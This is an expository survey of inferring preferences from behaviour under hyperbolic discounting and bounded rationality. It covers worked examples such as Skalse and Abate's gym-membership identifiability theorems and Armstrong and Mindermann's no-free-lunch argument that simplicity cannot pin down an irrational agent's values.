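The inference is limited to the types that the model's designers included. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) describes a walker who avoids donuts for a different reason. This walker has an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2, each with its own utility function and exponential discount factor. System 2 chooses the action, but overruling system 1 carries a penalty of ψ times the utility that system 1 loses.

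Suppose a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. For a snack right now, the donut scores −1 and the kale scores 1 − ψ, so the person chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2. For a snack tomorrow, system 1's loss from choosing kale counts for less because system 1 discounts more heavily. If the discount factors are 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the person chooses kale whenever ψ is at most 2 × 0.99/0.6, or 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 therefore orders kale for tomorrow but eats a donut today, which is the usual sign of hyperbolic discounting.

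Peysakhovich put this walker on a small grid with one donut and one kale smoothie, and set ψ to 5. The walker starts in the corner and goes around the donut to reach the kale, although a shorter path exists. It passes one step away from the donut if system 1 foresees what system 2 will do, and much farther away otherwise.

An observer who considers only consistent, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic walkers would probably class this walker with Beth. But the two explanations lead to different advice. Beth likes donuts but prefers the café, so she would be glad of a donut if the café closed. Peysakhovich's walker would be better off with nothing, if system 2's utility is what counts. Treating system 2 as the real person also gives an adviser a single standard of welfare, whereas with a hyperbolic discounter the adviser has to decide whether to serve today's self or tomorrow's. Someone who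 thinks that enjoying a donut is part of a good life could reject that standard.

Peysakhovich simulated walks from starting points all over the grid and tried to recover the utilities. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that these walkers like donuts, even when given the true discount factors, because walkers who start close to the donut eat it. Models with the right kind of system 1 correctly inferred that only system 1 likes donuts. When the real system 1 had foresight, a model whose system 1 had none was as misleading as the standard one. A model that gave system 1 foresight when the real one had none still ranked the foods correctly.

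### The task left until the last day

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* applies joint inference to procrastination. Someone has ten days to finish a task. Doing the work lowers their utility by 1 that day, the reward arrives a day later, and each day they put off the work reduces the reward by 0.1. A consistent person who wants the reward does the work immediately.

A naive hyperbolic discounter may keep putting the work off. Suppose k = 2 and the reward is 4. Working today is worth 4/3 − 1, or 0.33. Working tomorrow is worth 3.9/5 − 1/3, or 0.45, so they decide to wait. They make the same choice each day until, after eight days, the reward has fallen to 3.2 and there is no later chance to earn it. Working is now worth 3.2/3 − 1, or 0.07, which is still more than zero, so they do it.

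The book compares two observers who watch this happen day by day. Both know the costs but not the reward or α. The first assumes the person is a consistent agent, and the second also allows for naive hyperbolic discounting, with k between 0 and 4. When only the last opportunity remains, the first is almost certain that the person doesn't think the task is worth doing, and gives a probability of 0.005 that they will do it at the last minute. The second gives a probability of about 0.2, which is still low because the person may be consistent and uninterested, or may discount too steeply to work even then.

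When the person finally does the work, the observer who assumed consistency has to switch to inferring a high reward and extreme noise, since only a very erratic person would have passed up such a good option for so long. The other observer also raises their estimate of the reward but hardly changes their estimate of α. This observer sees the person as a procrastinator who cares about the task rather than someone who acts at random.

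The book also gives an example of how an observer can mistake short-sightedness for a strong preference. A person chooses repeatedly between chocolate and a mystery prize, and starts with chocolate. The mystery prize is the same every time, with a 0.3 probability of being champagne (worth 20) and a 0.7 probability of being nothing. If the person plans ahead and has ten choices, chocolate must be worth at least 16.2 to them, because trying the mystery prize once would show whether they could have champagne from then on. With only two choices, the minimum is 9.2. If they look just one choice ahead, they will pick chocolate whenever it is worth more than 6. An observer who assumes good planning will therefore conclude that a person who had more chances to explore must like chocolate more.

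### When waiting is reasonable

The procrastination example assumes that the work is equally unpleasant every day. But it can vary in practice, and even a consistent person may wait for a free afternoon. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies this case. In its model, the net benefit of doing the task is a fresh draw from the same distribution each day, and the observer knows exactly how likely the person is to finish on each day if they haven't already.

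Heidhues and Strack prove that this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whether the person is consistent or present-biased. They also prove the converse: for any pattern of completion probabilities that never falls, any long-run discount factor γ, and any present-bias factor β, some distribution of daily benefits fits the pattern exactly, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. We can therefore learn nothing about β, γ or naivety from completion times alone. This is because a person deciding whether to wait compares today's draw with the prospect of a better one, and changing the distribution can offset any change in how much they care about the future.

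In one of their examples, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has β = 1 and the other β = 0.8, and the hassle of paying follows a slightly different distribution for each. Their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both have about a 73 percent chance of paying on the last day if they haven't already paid.

The assumed shape of the distribution can therefore determine the answer. In another example, a consistent person has five days to finish a task and the daily benefits are uniformly distributed. The analyst knows their mean and variance and also knows that γ = 1, but has to guess the shape:

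| Assumed distribution | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 |

These estimates assume naivety, but assuming sophistication changes them by less than 0.01. The worst estimate comes from the extreme-value family, which researchers often use because it simplifies the mathematics. Such errors are hard to detect from the fit, since some of the wrong distributions reproduce the completion rates almost perfectly.

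The two observers in the book can learn something about bias from timing only because they know how burdensome the work is each day. Otherwise, they would need more evidence. Heidhues and Strack consider asking a person every day how much they would pay to be rid of the task, for instance by having someone else file their tax return. As the deadline approaches, this amount changes quickly if the person is waiting for a better day, because the chances of a good day run out, and more slowly if they are merely impatient. With 20 days of answers, an analyst who already knows γ can estimate β quite closely for a sophisticated person, but five days are not enough in their example.

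### Later versions of joint inference

Evans and colleagues inferred utilities and the discount rate together, but assumed the hyperbolic form. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, take the utilities as known and infer the parameters of a more general discount function. Their data are the moments when an agent switches from one action to another. The two actions must have equal value at such a moment, so the method finds the parameters that bring the two values closest together.

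The agent in their model has a rational motive for hyperbolic discounting. It believes that the opportunity to earn rewards could end at any moment, at a constant rate that it doesn't know. If its uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution, the chance that the opportunity lasts until time t is 1/(1 + t/b)^a, where a and b describe the distribution. Setting a = 1 and b = 1/k gives the usual hyperbolic function. (For a steady stream of rewards with no end date, a must be greater than 1, or the total value is infinite.)

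Unlike Alice, this agent becomes more patient over time, because its estimate of the risk falls the longer the opportunity lasts. In one of the two test problems, it first spends its income and later starts to invest. Alice becomes less patient as she gets closer to the donut, because her discount function restarts at every step. An observer therefore can't tell from a fitted hyperbolic curve whether a person is inconsistent or has sensibly learned that a risk is small.

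On simulated data for both problems, the method's error was lowest near the true values of a and b. Schultheis and colleagues did not test it on people. The method requires the observer to know how the environment works and what every outcome is worth.

Other researchers model limits on planning instead of time inconsistency. Jacob et al. (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both a person's goals and how much computation they put into a decision. Their models did at least as well as softmax models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant, and predicting moves in human chess games. The inferred budgets also correlated with measures of players' skill and task difficulty. This is firmer evidence than agreement with human judges, because the chess predictions can be checked against moves people actually made.

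A person may also make mistakes because they are still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the utility function of someone who improves with practice, for example by gradually approaching a softmax policy. They prove that some inference methods have guarantees, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

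In all of this work, the researcher specifies in advance how the agent might depart from good planning. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) tries to learn these departures from data instead. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines how much cannot be inferred about the agent's preferences even when the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts.

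## A gym membership: what stays hidden when the bias is known exactly

In the previous sections, observers usually had to infer both how an agent discounts and what it values. Suppose instead that an observer already knows the agent's discount function, its noise parameter, and whether it is naive or sophisticated, and has watched long enough to learn its policy exactly. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this observer may still be unable to tell what would be best for the agent in the long run.

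Their example is a gym. At the front desk, a person can buy a membership or go home. If they buy it, they can exercise or go home, and if they exercise, they enjoy the benefits afterwards. Buying has a utility of −1, exercising −16, the benefits 30, and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step, so d(t) = 1/(1 + t) and the first three weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the desk, the possible plans are worth:

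- buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1
- buy, then go home: −1
- go home at once: 0

The best plan is to buy the membership and exercise. But once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so they prefer to go home.

### Three ways to deal with a change of mind

A naive person buys the membership and then goes home without exercising, which is the worst of the three outcomes judged from the desk. A sophisticated person foresees this and goes home without buying it. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute agent, which makes the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer something else. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises.

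With softmax noise and α = 1, the three types behave as follows:

| Agent | Chance of buying | Chance of exercising after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 73% | 88% |
| Naive | 73% | 27% |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 27% |

Under exponential discounting, preferences don't reverse as rewards get closer, so the three types make the same choices. If γ = 0.6, exercising is worth −9.6 + 10.8 = 1.2 from the desk and −16 + 18 = 2 after the purchase, so all three prefer it to going home both times. The naive person predicts their later choice correctly, the sophisticated person has no temptation to guard against, and the resolute person never has to overrule a later preference.

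Only exponential discounting guarantees this in every environment, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955. With other discount functions, the types may still agree in a particular case. For example, if exercising had a utility of −14, all three hyperbolic types would buy the membership and exercise.

A resolute agent also has to keep track of time. Suppose it can choose between a reward of 2 immediately and a reward of 3 one step later. If it faces this choice at the start, it compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it faces the choice after two steps, it still uses the weights from the start, so it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues that an earlier attempt to train artificial agents with hyperbolic discounting overlooked this need for time-dependent policies. The paper's own method allows for such policies and reached high returns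 faster.

### Two people who make the same choices

A second naive person has the same discount function. This person enjoys exercising (+14) but suffers for it afterwards (−30), perhaps because of a bad back. They also like buying the membership (+1), say because it comes with a free bag. Going home is again worth 0.

After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 to the first person and 14 − 30/2 = −1 to the second. Both compare this with 0 for going home.

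At the desk, a naive person adds the utility of buying to the value of the best plan that would follow. For the first person, that plan is to exercise, which is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 from the desk, so buying is worth −1 + 2 = 1. For the second, exercising would be worth 14/2 − 30/3 = −3, so the best plan is to go home, and buying is worth 1 + 0 = 1.

The Q-values are therefore the same for both people wherever they have a choice, and so are the choice probabilities at every noise level. But the best course for someone who did not discount at all is different:

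| Plan | First person's total utility | Second person's total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, exercise and take the consequences | −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 | 1 + 14 − 30 = −15 |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 1 |
| Go home at once | 0 | 0 |

The first person should buy the membership and exercise, but is failing to carry out that plan. The second never meant to exercise, and should buy the membership and go home.

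For sophisticated people, we need only change the value of buying to −1 in the second set of utilities. Both people then expect to go home after buying, so both value the purchase at −1. Without discounting, the first person should still buy and exercise, while the second should go home without buying.

The example does not depend on people ignoring the noise in their own future choices. The walkers in Evans and colleagues' model expect to choose noisily later on. If the naive gym-goers expected this too, and buying were worth 0.90 to the second person instead of 1, the two would still behave identically at α = 1, but only at that noise level.

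### What the theorems say

Theorems 6 and 7 describe every utility function that fits the behaviour of a softmax sophisticated or softmax naive agent. Two utility functions produce the same policy exactly when some function Φ gives

Q2(s, a) = Q1(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action. The Q-values are the sophisticated ones in Theorem 6 and the naive ones in Theorem 7. As with ordinary potential shaping, subtracting the same number from every action in a state leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

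Exponential discounting has a simple formula for the shaped utilities. For other discount functions, we have to calculate them backwards from the last step. In the gym example, let Φ be 60 for the state after exercising and 0 elsewhere. The benefits then fall from 30 to −30. To keep the value of exercising at −1, the utility of exercising itself must be −1 + 30/2 = 14. To keep the value of buying at 1 for a naive person, the utility of buying must be 1, because going home is now the best plan after the purchase. These are the second person's utilities. Skalse and Abate prove that this construction works for any Φ.

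All these results assume an episodic environment, one that must end within a fixed number of steps. Without an end, a hyperbolic agent's total utility could be infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

Theorems 8 and 9 ask whether an observer can use the inferred utilities to work out what to do under a different discount function. Let d1 be the agent's discount function and d2 the other one. Theorem 9 applies if

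d1(1)/d1(0) ≠ d2(1)/d2(0)

that is, if the two functions discount the first step differently. Then for every utility function U1 there is another, U2, that gives the same policy under d1 but a different one under d2. The best exponential policy is also ambiguous in this way unless γ equals d1(1)/d1(0). The theorem covers any episodic environment in which the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching at least one state before the end, which includes nearly all environments of interest.

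The proof uses a loan at the agent's own interest rate. Suppose buying the membership adds 20 units of utility, but either exercising or going home afterwards subtracts 40. The gym-goer gives the next step a weight of one half, so the gain and loss cancel and none of their choices change. Without discounting, the loan loses 20 units, which lowers the gym-goer's total for buying and exercising from 13 to −7, so they would do better to stay at home. The argument holds whether the gym-goer is naive or sophisticated.

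Theorem 8 covers discount functions that differ at any delay the agent could face, even if they agree about the first step. Its guarantee is weaker, because the problem need only arise in some environment. For example, exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 gives the first step the same weight as the gym-goer does, but gives the second step a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/3. This difference matters in the gym environment, where with γ = 0.5 the first person should go straight home and the second should buy the membership.

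Both theorems also apply when the agent discounts exponentially and the observer wants to use a different γ. An adviser can then avoid the problem by accepting the agent's own level of patience. This doesn't work for a naive hyperbolic agent. Even if the adviser keeps the two gym-goers' discount function and adopts the preferences they have at the desk, the first wants their later self to exercise after buying a membership and the second wants theirs to go home.

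Resolute agents are harder to classify. Theorems 6 and 7 leave them out because their choices depend on the time and the utility function does not. Theorem 9 includes them, but the choice between 2 now and 3 one step later is an exception. Suppose the observer knows that α = 1 but not the two rewards, u and v, and sees a resolute agent face the choice both at the start and after two steps. The log odds of taking the sooner reward give two equations:

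u − v/2 = 0.5

u/3 − v/4 = −0.083

The only solution is u = 2 and v = 3, which is enough to work out the best choice under any discount function. The loan fails here because it isn't neutral for a resolute agent who takes it after two steps. A naive or sophisticated agent would choose with the same probabilities both times, so the observer would have only the first equation.

### Why this matters to an adviser

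Suppose a health insurer wants to help people who buy gym memberships and don't use them, so it offers a contract in which members lose a deposit if they don't exercise. If the deposit is large enough to get them to exercise, it raises the first person's undiscounted utility by 14 and lowers the second's by 16. No matter how long the insurer keeps records of the gym as it is now, it can't tell from them which kind of person a member is.

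Under the standard decision models, this kind of ambiguity caused trouble only in a new environment, but here it causes trouble in the same gym as soon as the insurer tries to improve on the members' choices instead of just predicting them.

### Restricting the utilities

One response is to rule out some utilities in advance. If the insurer knows that buying is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, a naive person's behaviour reveals everything else. Let E be the utility of exercising and J that of its consequences. The two choices then give:

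E/2 + J/3 = 2

E + J/2 = −1

The only solution is E = −16 and J = 30. But the same knowledge does not help with a sophisticated person. They expect to go home after buying, so we can't infer anything about how they value exercise from their decision at the desk.

Looser assumptions can fail even for a naive person. Assuming only that nobody enjoys exercising would rule out the person with the bad back, but not someone with utilities of +1 for buying, −1.5 for exercising and +1 for the benefits. This person also behaves exactly like the first one. Without discounting, they too should buy the membership and go home.

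Rawat and Rust note that economists commonly assume a formula for utility with a few unknown parameters. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) shows that, in a model with a fixed end date, such restrictions can yield a unique answer for a sophisticated agent with present bias. But they can also be arbitrary. Estimates of present bias from timing depend on assumed distributions, for which Heidhues and Strack saw "no convincing economic motivation" in most contexts.

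### Changing the gym, or asking

The theorems concern behaviour in a single environment, so a new offer can help. Suppose the gym replaces its ordinary membership with a binding one, which people can buy only if they commit to exercising. A naive or sophisticated person then decides everything at the desk:

| Person | Value of the binding membership | Chance of buying it (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First, naive or sophisticated | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | 73% |
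| Second, naive | 1 + 7 − 10 = −2 | 12% |
| Second, sophisticated | −1 + 7 − 10 = −4 | 2% |

A few dozen decisions would be enough to tell the first person from either version of the second. The observer doesn't need the exact utilities. If a naive person buys both kinds of membership 73 percent of the time, exercises after 27 percent of ordinary purchases, and values going home at 0, then the benefits must be worth at least 6 to them. Every remaining combination of utilities implies that, without discounting, they should buy and exercise.

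However, the observer has to assume that going home is worth the same before and after the purchase. Without that assumption, the observer can't rule out someone with the hidden loan of 20, who would also buy the binding membership 73 percent of the time, although without discounting they should stay at home.

It might be easier to ask people how they feel during and after exercise. The two gym-goers would give opposite answers, and the theorems don't rule out using them. Asking people what they want is less helpful, because the first person would say at the desk that they want to exercise and after paying that they want to go home, and could be honest both times.

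### Whose preferences count

Even if we knew every utility, we would still have to decide which of these answers to act on. Many economists use the long-run criterion, treating present bias as an error and measuring a person's welfare with β set to 1. The higher cigarette tax in Gruber and Koszegi's model depends on such a judgement.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't justify this criterion. Someone might trust the earlier choice because temptation had not yet set in, or the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them and overthink it from a distance. Letting people choose which self should decide doesn't settle the matter, because they would have to choose in advance, and whether advance choices are the better guide is the point in dispute.

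Bernheim and Rangel propose a more cautious standard, under which x is better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a sophisticated person with β = 0.7 and γ = 1 can receive 10 units of utility in period 3 or a smaller amount in period 1.

| Amount in period 1 | Long-run criterion | Bernheim and Rangel |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.9 | Wait for the 10 | Wait for the 10 |
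| 4.9 to 7 | Wait for the 10 | No verdict |
| 7 to 10 | Wait for the 10 | Take the smaller amount |

The upper limit is 7, which is what the later reward is worth to the person in period 1 (0.7 × 10). The lower limit comes from choices made in stages. Suppose that in period 2 the person can take 7.1 at once or wait for the 10. They will take the 7.1, because the 10 is then worth only 7 to them. In period 1, they foresee this and value the 7.1 at 4.97, so they will take an immediate 5 instead. They have chosen 5 even though 10 was available, so we can't conclude by this standard that the 10 is better.

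Because the standard is this cautious, it often cannot rank two options. If β is 0.95 and each period is a day, it does not rank 10 units in 30 days against any immediate amount between 2.1 and 9.5. Bernheim and Rangel accept that in such cases the standard may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.

They also offer a partial defence of the long-run criterion. If we ignore choices made in stages and count only full commitments, the best way to spread a budget over time is the one the person prefers in the first period. When that period is short, this is close to the long-run answer. The first self's preference is used because nobody can choose their past consumption, so we can't learn from choices how later selves would judge the whole path. In the gym example, this version of the criterion would support a commitment to exercise that the first person made at the desk.

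Robert Sugden objects that much of behavioural welfare economics assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose hidden preferences are distorted by mistakes. Thoma (2021) defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach against this criticism, but argues that it requires economists to rethink why they defer to people's choices.

Rasmusen (2012) treats the successive selves more like different people and asks whether those who gain could compensate those who lose. In the gym example, the first person's earlier self loses 16 by exercising and the later self gains 30, so the gain is large enough to compensate for the loss. But Rasmusen warns that the argument depends on whether the later self controls enough income to pay and whether the earlier self would accept.

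In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim moves away from some of his earlier positions and would overrule a choice only if the person would choose differently in another situation and has misunderstood the options in this one. If the first person is naive, their purchase is a mistake by this test, because they wrongly expect to exercise. Their later decision to go home is not a mistake, because by then they know exactly what they are giving up. An adviser who accepts the test could warn them before they buy, but would have no grounds for making them exercise once they had paid.

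## An agent whose rationality is unknown: the no-free-lunch theorem

The insurer in the gym example could know exactly how its customers discounted and whether they foresaw their own changes of mind, but nobody knows this much about real people. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines an observer who lacks this knowledge but has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. The observer only has to find a reasonable account of roughly what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem, and wrote that researchers had made very little progress on it.

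Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why it is hard to infer a person's utility function when their rationality is unknown. They describe a person as a utility function U paired with a planner p (their name for the decision model) that turns U into a policy. A pair fits if p(U) is the policy the person follows. The observer knows this policy perfectly and has to work out which pair produced it.

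### Any utility function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with the theorem that for every policy and every utility function, some planner turns that utility function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the utility function and always produce that policy.

Suppose the toy smoker has the same utilities as before (the first row of the table) and smokes every week. A naive smoker with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.8 values trying today at 9.78, and smoking today and trying next week at 10.16. So every week they smoke and plan to try the next week. This is a sensible explanation of their behaviour, but the other four explanations in the table fit it just as well.

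| Explanation | Planner | Utility of smoking, trying, being free | What a helper should want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrastinating | Naive, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.9 | 1, −2, 2 | An attempt to quit now |
| Indifferent | Smokes whatever the utilities are | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest utility this week | 1, 0, 1 | No attempts to quit |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest utility this week | −1, 0, −1 | An attempt every week, preferably a failed one |
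| Reversed | Flips the sign of every utility, then procrastinates | −1, 2, −2 | No attempts to quit |

The helper in the last column uses γ = 0.9 and has no present bias. The greedy utility function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. It also gives 1 to being free, because a free person can do only one thing.

Watching the same agent in a second environment doesn't help here, although it could remove much of the ambiguity when the observer knew the planner. If a clinic offers the smoker a payment and they try to quit, the indifferent planner becomes "smokes in ordinary weeks and tries to quit when there is a payment", and the greedy utility function gives 1 to trying in weeks with a payment.

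Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because the probability of the policy under a given utility function depends on how likely each planner is:

P(π|U) = Σ P(π|U, p) × P(p)

The sum is over planners. An observer can't calculate the left-hand side without a prior P(p), and that prior can't be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

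### What this ignorance can cost

Suppose a machine has to decide for the smoker and doesn't know which row of the table is right. Its regret is the value of the best policy under the true utility function minus the value of the policy it chose. With the procrastinator's utilities, trying every week is worth 12.73 and smoking every week is worth 10, the lowest value of any policy. If the machine makes the smoker try every week, its regret is zero under the procrastinating explanation and 2.73 under the reversed one. If it tosses a coin once to choose between the two policies, its expected regret is 1.36 under either explanation, which is the smallest worst-case expected regret any policy can achieve.

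The general result is that for any policy π,

max Reg(π, U) ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, U)

where the maximum on the left is over utility functions, and the one on the right is over both policies and utility functions. (Utilities must lie between −1 and 1, or regret could grow without limit.) A machine that can't rule out any utility function therefore risks at least half of the worst possible regret, whatever it does.

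The proof starts with the utility function that has the largest gap in value between its best and worst policies. Negating this function swaps the best and worst policies. With values measured under the original function, the regret of π under that function is the best policy's value minus π's value, and its regret under the negated function is π's value minus the worst policy's value. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one must be half the gap or more.

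Armstrong and Mindermann took the bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. NeurIPS accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018 and published its reviews. One reviewer saw little new in this part and thought the important contribution was the part that follows.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Other no-free-lunch theorems rarely matter in practice. No method can predict every possible sequence of zeros and ones better than guessing, but after 010101 most of us expect a zero, because "alternate" is the simplest rule that fits. This preference for simple rules is called Occam's razor, and we might hope it also favours the procrastination explanation over the strange ones.

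Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. They show that the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs, which they call degenerate, are among the simplest that fit. The argument has two steps:

- Anyone who has a planner and a utility function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes one short instruction. So the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
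- Anyone who has the policy can build the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions. The greedy pair, for example, needs a rule that gives 1 to whatever the policy does, and a loop that finds the action with the highest number.

The degenerate pairs are therefore at most a constant, c, longer than the simplest pair that fits (Proposition 7). For any pair that fits, the reversed pair, with both signs flipped, also fits, and its length differs by at most c (Proposition 8). So we can't use simplicity to determine whether the smoker wants to be free of cigarettes or dreads it.

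Armstrong and Mindermann prove both propositions, but only for a c-reasonable programming language, in which building a degenerate pair from another pair, or flipping both signs, never adds more than c to the length of the shortest program. Given this definition, the proofs take only a few lines. How much they show depends on whether c is small for ordinary languages, which it probably is, since the operations are so basic. But one could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the procrastinating pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. The propositions fail in that language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

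A small c can also matter. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so if flipping the signs took 20 bits, the reversed explanation would be about a million times less likely than the procrastinating one. But the reversed explanation is not necessarily longer. Engineers write programs that minimise costs as readily as programs that maximise rewards, and the two are about equally long.

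A commenter called Veedrac, replying to Armstrong's *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, describes a chess program that looks for the move with the highest score. If someone reverses the scores, makes the program look for the lowest one, and runs it on a computer that stores plus and minus signs the other way round, exactly the same wires are active as in the original.

Other measures of simplicity seem to work no better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, this requires a planner that can read the program that computes the utilities. Limiting only the complexity of the utility function favours the indifferent pair, whose utilities are all zero. Limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring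 the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but one could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some of the person's situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Propositions 7 and 8 leave open whether the sensible pair is also among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not (Conjecture 9), but their arguments are mostly informal.

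Their main argument is that a sensible pair has to specify how large each human mistake is. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is for them and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. By contrast, the indifferent and greedy explanations imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy explanation implies that they make the worst possible mistake at every step.

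Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which answers to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So choosing one set of judgements seems to require information that isn't in the policy. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer people's values from their behaviour, without success.

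These arguments make it plausible that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture also requires it to be more complex than the degenerate pairs. Those pairs contain the person's policy, which is itself extremely complex. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the smoker would ever do works by applying a present-biased planner to their tastes. Then the sensible pair would be as short as any other pair that fits, including the degenerate ones. To support the conjecture, one would have to show that some shorter program produces the same behaviour without using sensible preferences. Nobody has shown this, though it may well be true, since evolution didn't build brains with a separate planner and set of preferences.

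Armstrong restates the case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, arguing that biases and preferences together contain more information than the policy does, so the extra information has to come from elsewhere. But answering more questions doesn't always take a much longer program. If the shortest program for the policy already contained a planner and a utility function, a few more lines would compare the policy's choices with the best ones under that utility function and list every mistake.

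The reviewer who praised the simplicity result also objected that the draft assumed a precise gap in complexity between the sensible pair and the policy without justifying it, and set no upper limit on the constant involved. The reviewer found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version makes the claim only as an informal conjecture.

One might also object that the argument proves too much. A physicist could likewise explain the whole history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens, yet physics seems to work. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong considers a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Choosing this theory by mistake does little harm because its predictions are the same, but choosing the wrong preferences can do a great deal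 of harm if someone then builds a machine to maximise them.

The conjecture is of limited importance because, even if the procrastinating explanation were the simplest of all, the reversed one would be nearly as simple, by Proposition 8. An observer needs at least one assumption, beyond simplicity, about the direction of people's preferences.

### How people read one another

Most of us would readily choose the procrastination explanation, and we are often right about such things. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can routinely infer preferences from behaviour because they share assumptions they did not learn from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions.

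In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that they come from empathy. We model others with the same mental machinery we use for ourselves, so explaining behavior as procrastination feels simple to us, much as an angry god once seemed a simple explanation of thunder. It would not be simple for an observer without that machinery. An AI could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational.

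Programmers can rely on these shared assumptions without noticing. Suppose a company trains a system to remove clickbait, which is roughly what people will click on but would not, on reflection, want to see. Staff who label examples of clickbait are judging what other people really want, whereas they could label photos of dogs by a fairly objective standard. Armstrong thinks this can work well because programmers and users make similar assumptions. He expects trouble when the two groups differ, or when the material is unlike anything the programmers labelled.

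Veedrac doubts that preferences are only a matter of interpretation. We could use a temperature scale whose numbers fall as things get hotter, but some things would still be hotter than others. Likewise, being in agony is worse for someone than being content, whatever sign a modeller gives it. Armstrong answers that an outside observer would not find any particular set of preferences in us. Veedrac has a point about experience, but it doesn't help an observer who has only the policy, because the policy doesn't include how people feel.

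Another of the paper's reviewers objected that it had no experiments with people, and that existing methods often perform well enough even when they don't recover the true utility function. That is fair if the goal is to do a task as well as an expert, but Christiano is interested in machines that should do better than the people they learn from. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person, mistakes included. To improve on the person, the machine has to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Christiano expects simple error models to be good enough for driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city.

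### Looking inside the agent, or asking

The theorem assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. Two people with the same policy can have different mental processes, so evidence about those processes goes beyond what the theorem covers.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think that Bob is bluffing, or she may want to flatter him and think that he will win. Suppose we can read her program, and it is one of two that would both call here. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want to flatter him.

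But we can only tell them apart if the variable a programmer named "chance of winning" really stands for the chance of winning, and the parts of a brain have no such labels.

Even a complete description of an agent's mechanism does not always show what it values. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent programmed only to keep pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press another until the outsider flips the switch again. The agent may value pressing the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may value pressing the second, in which case the switch frees it from some constraint. Or the switch may change what it enjoys.

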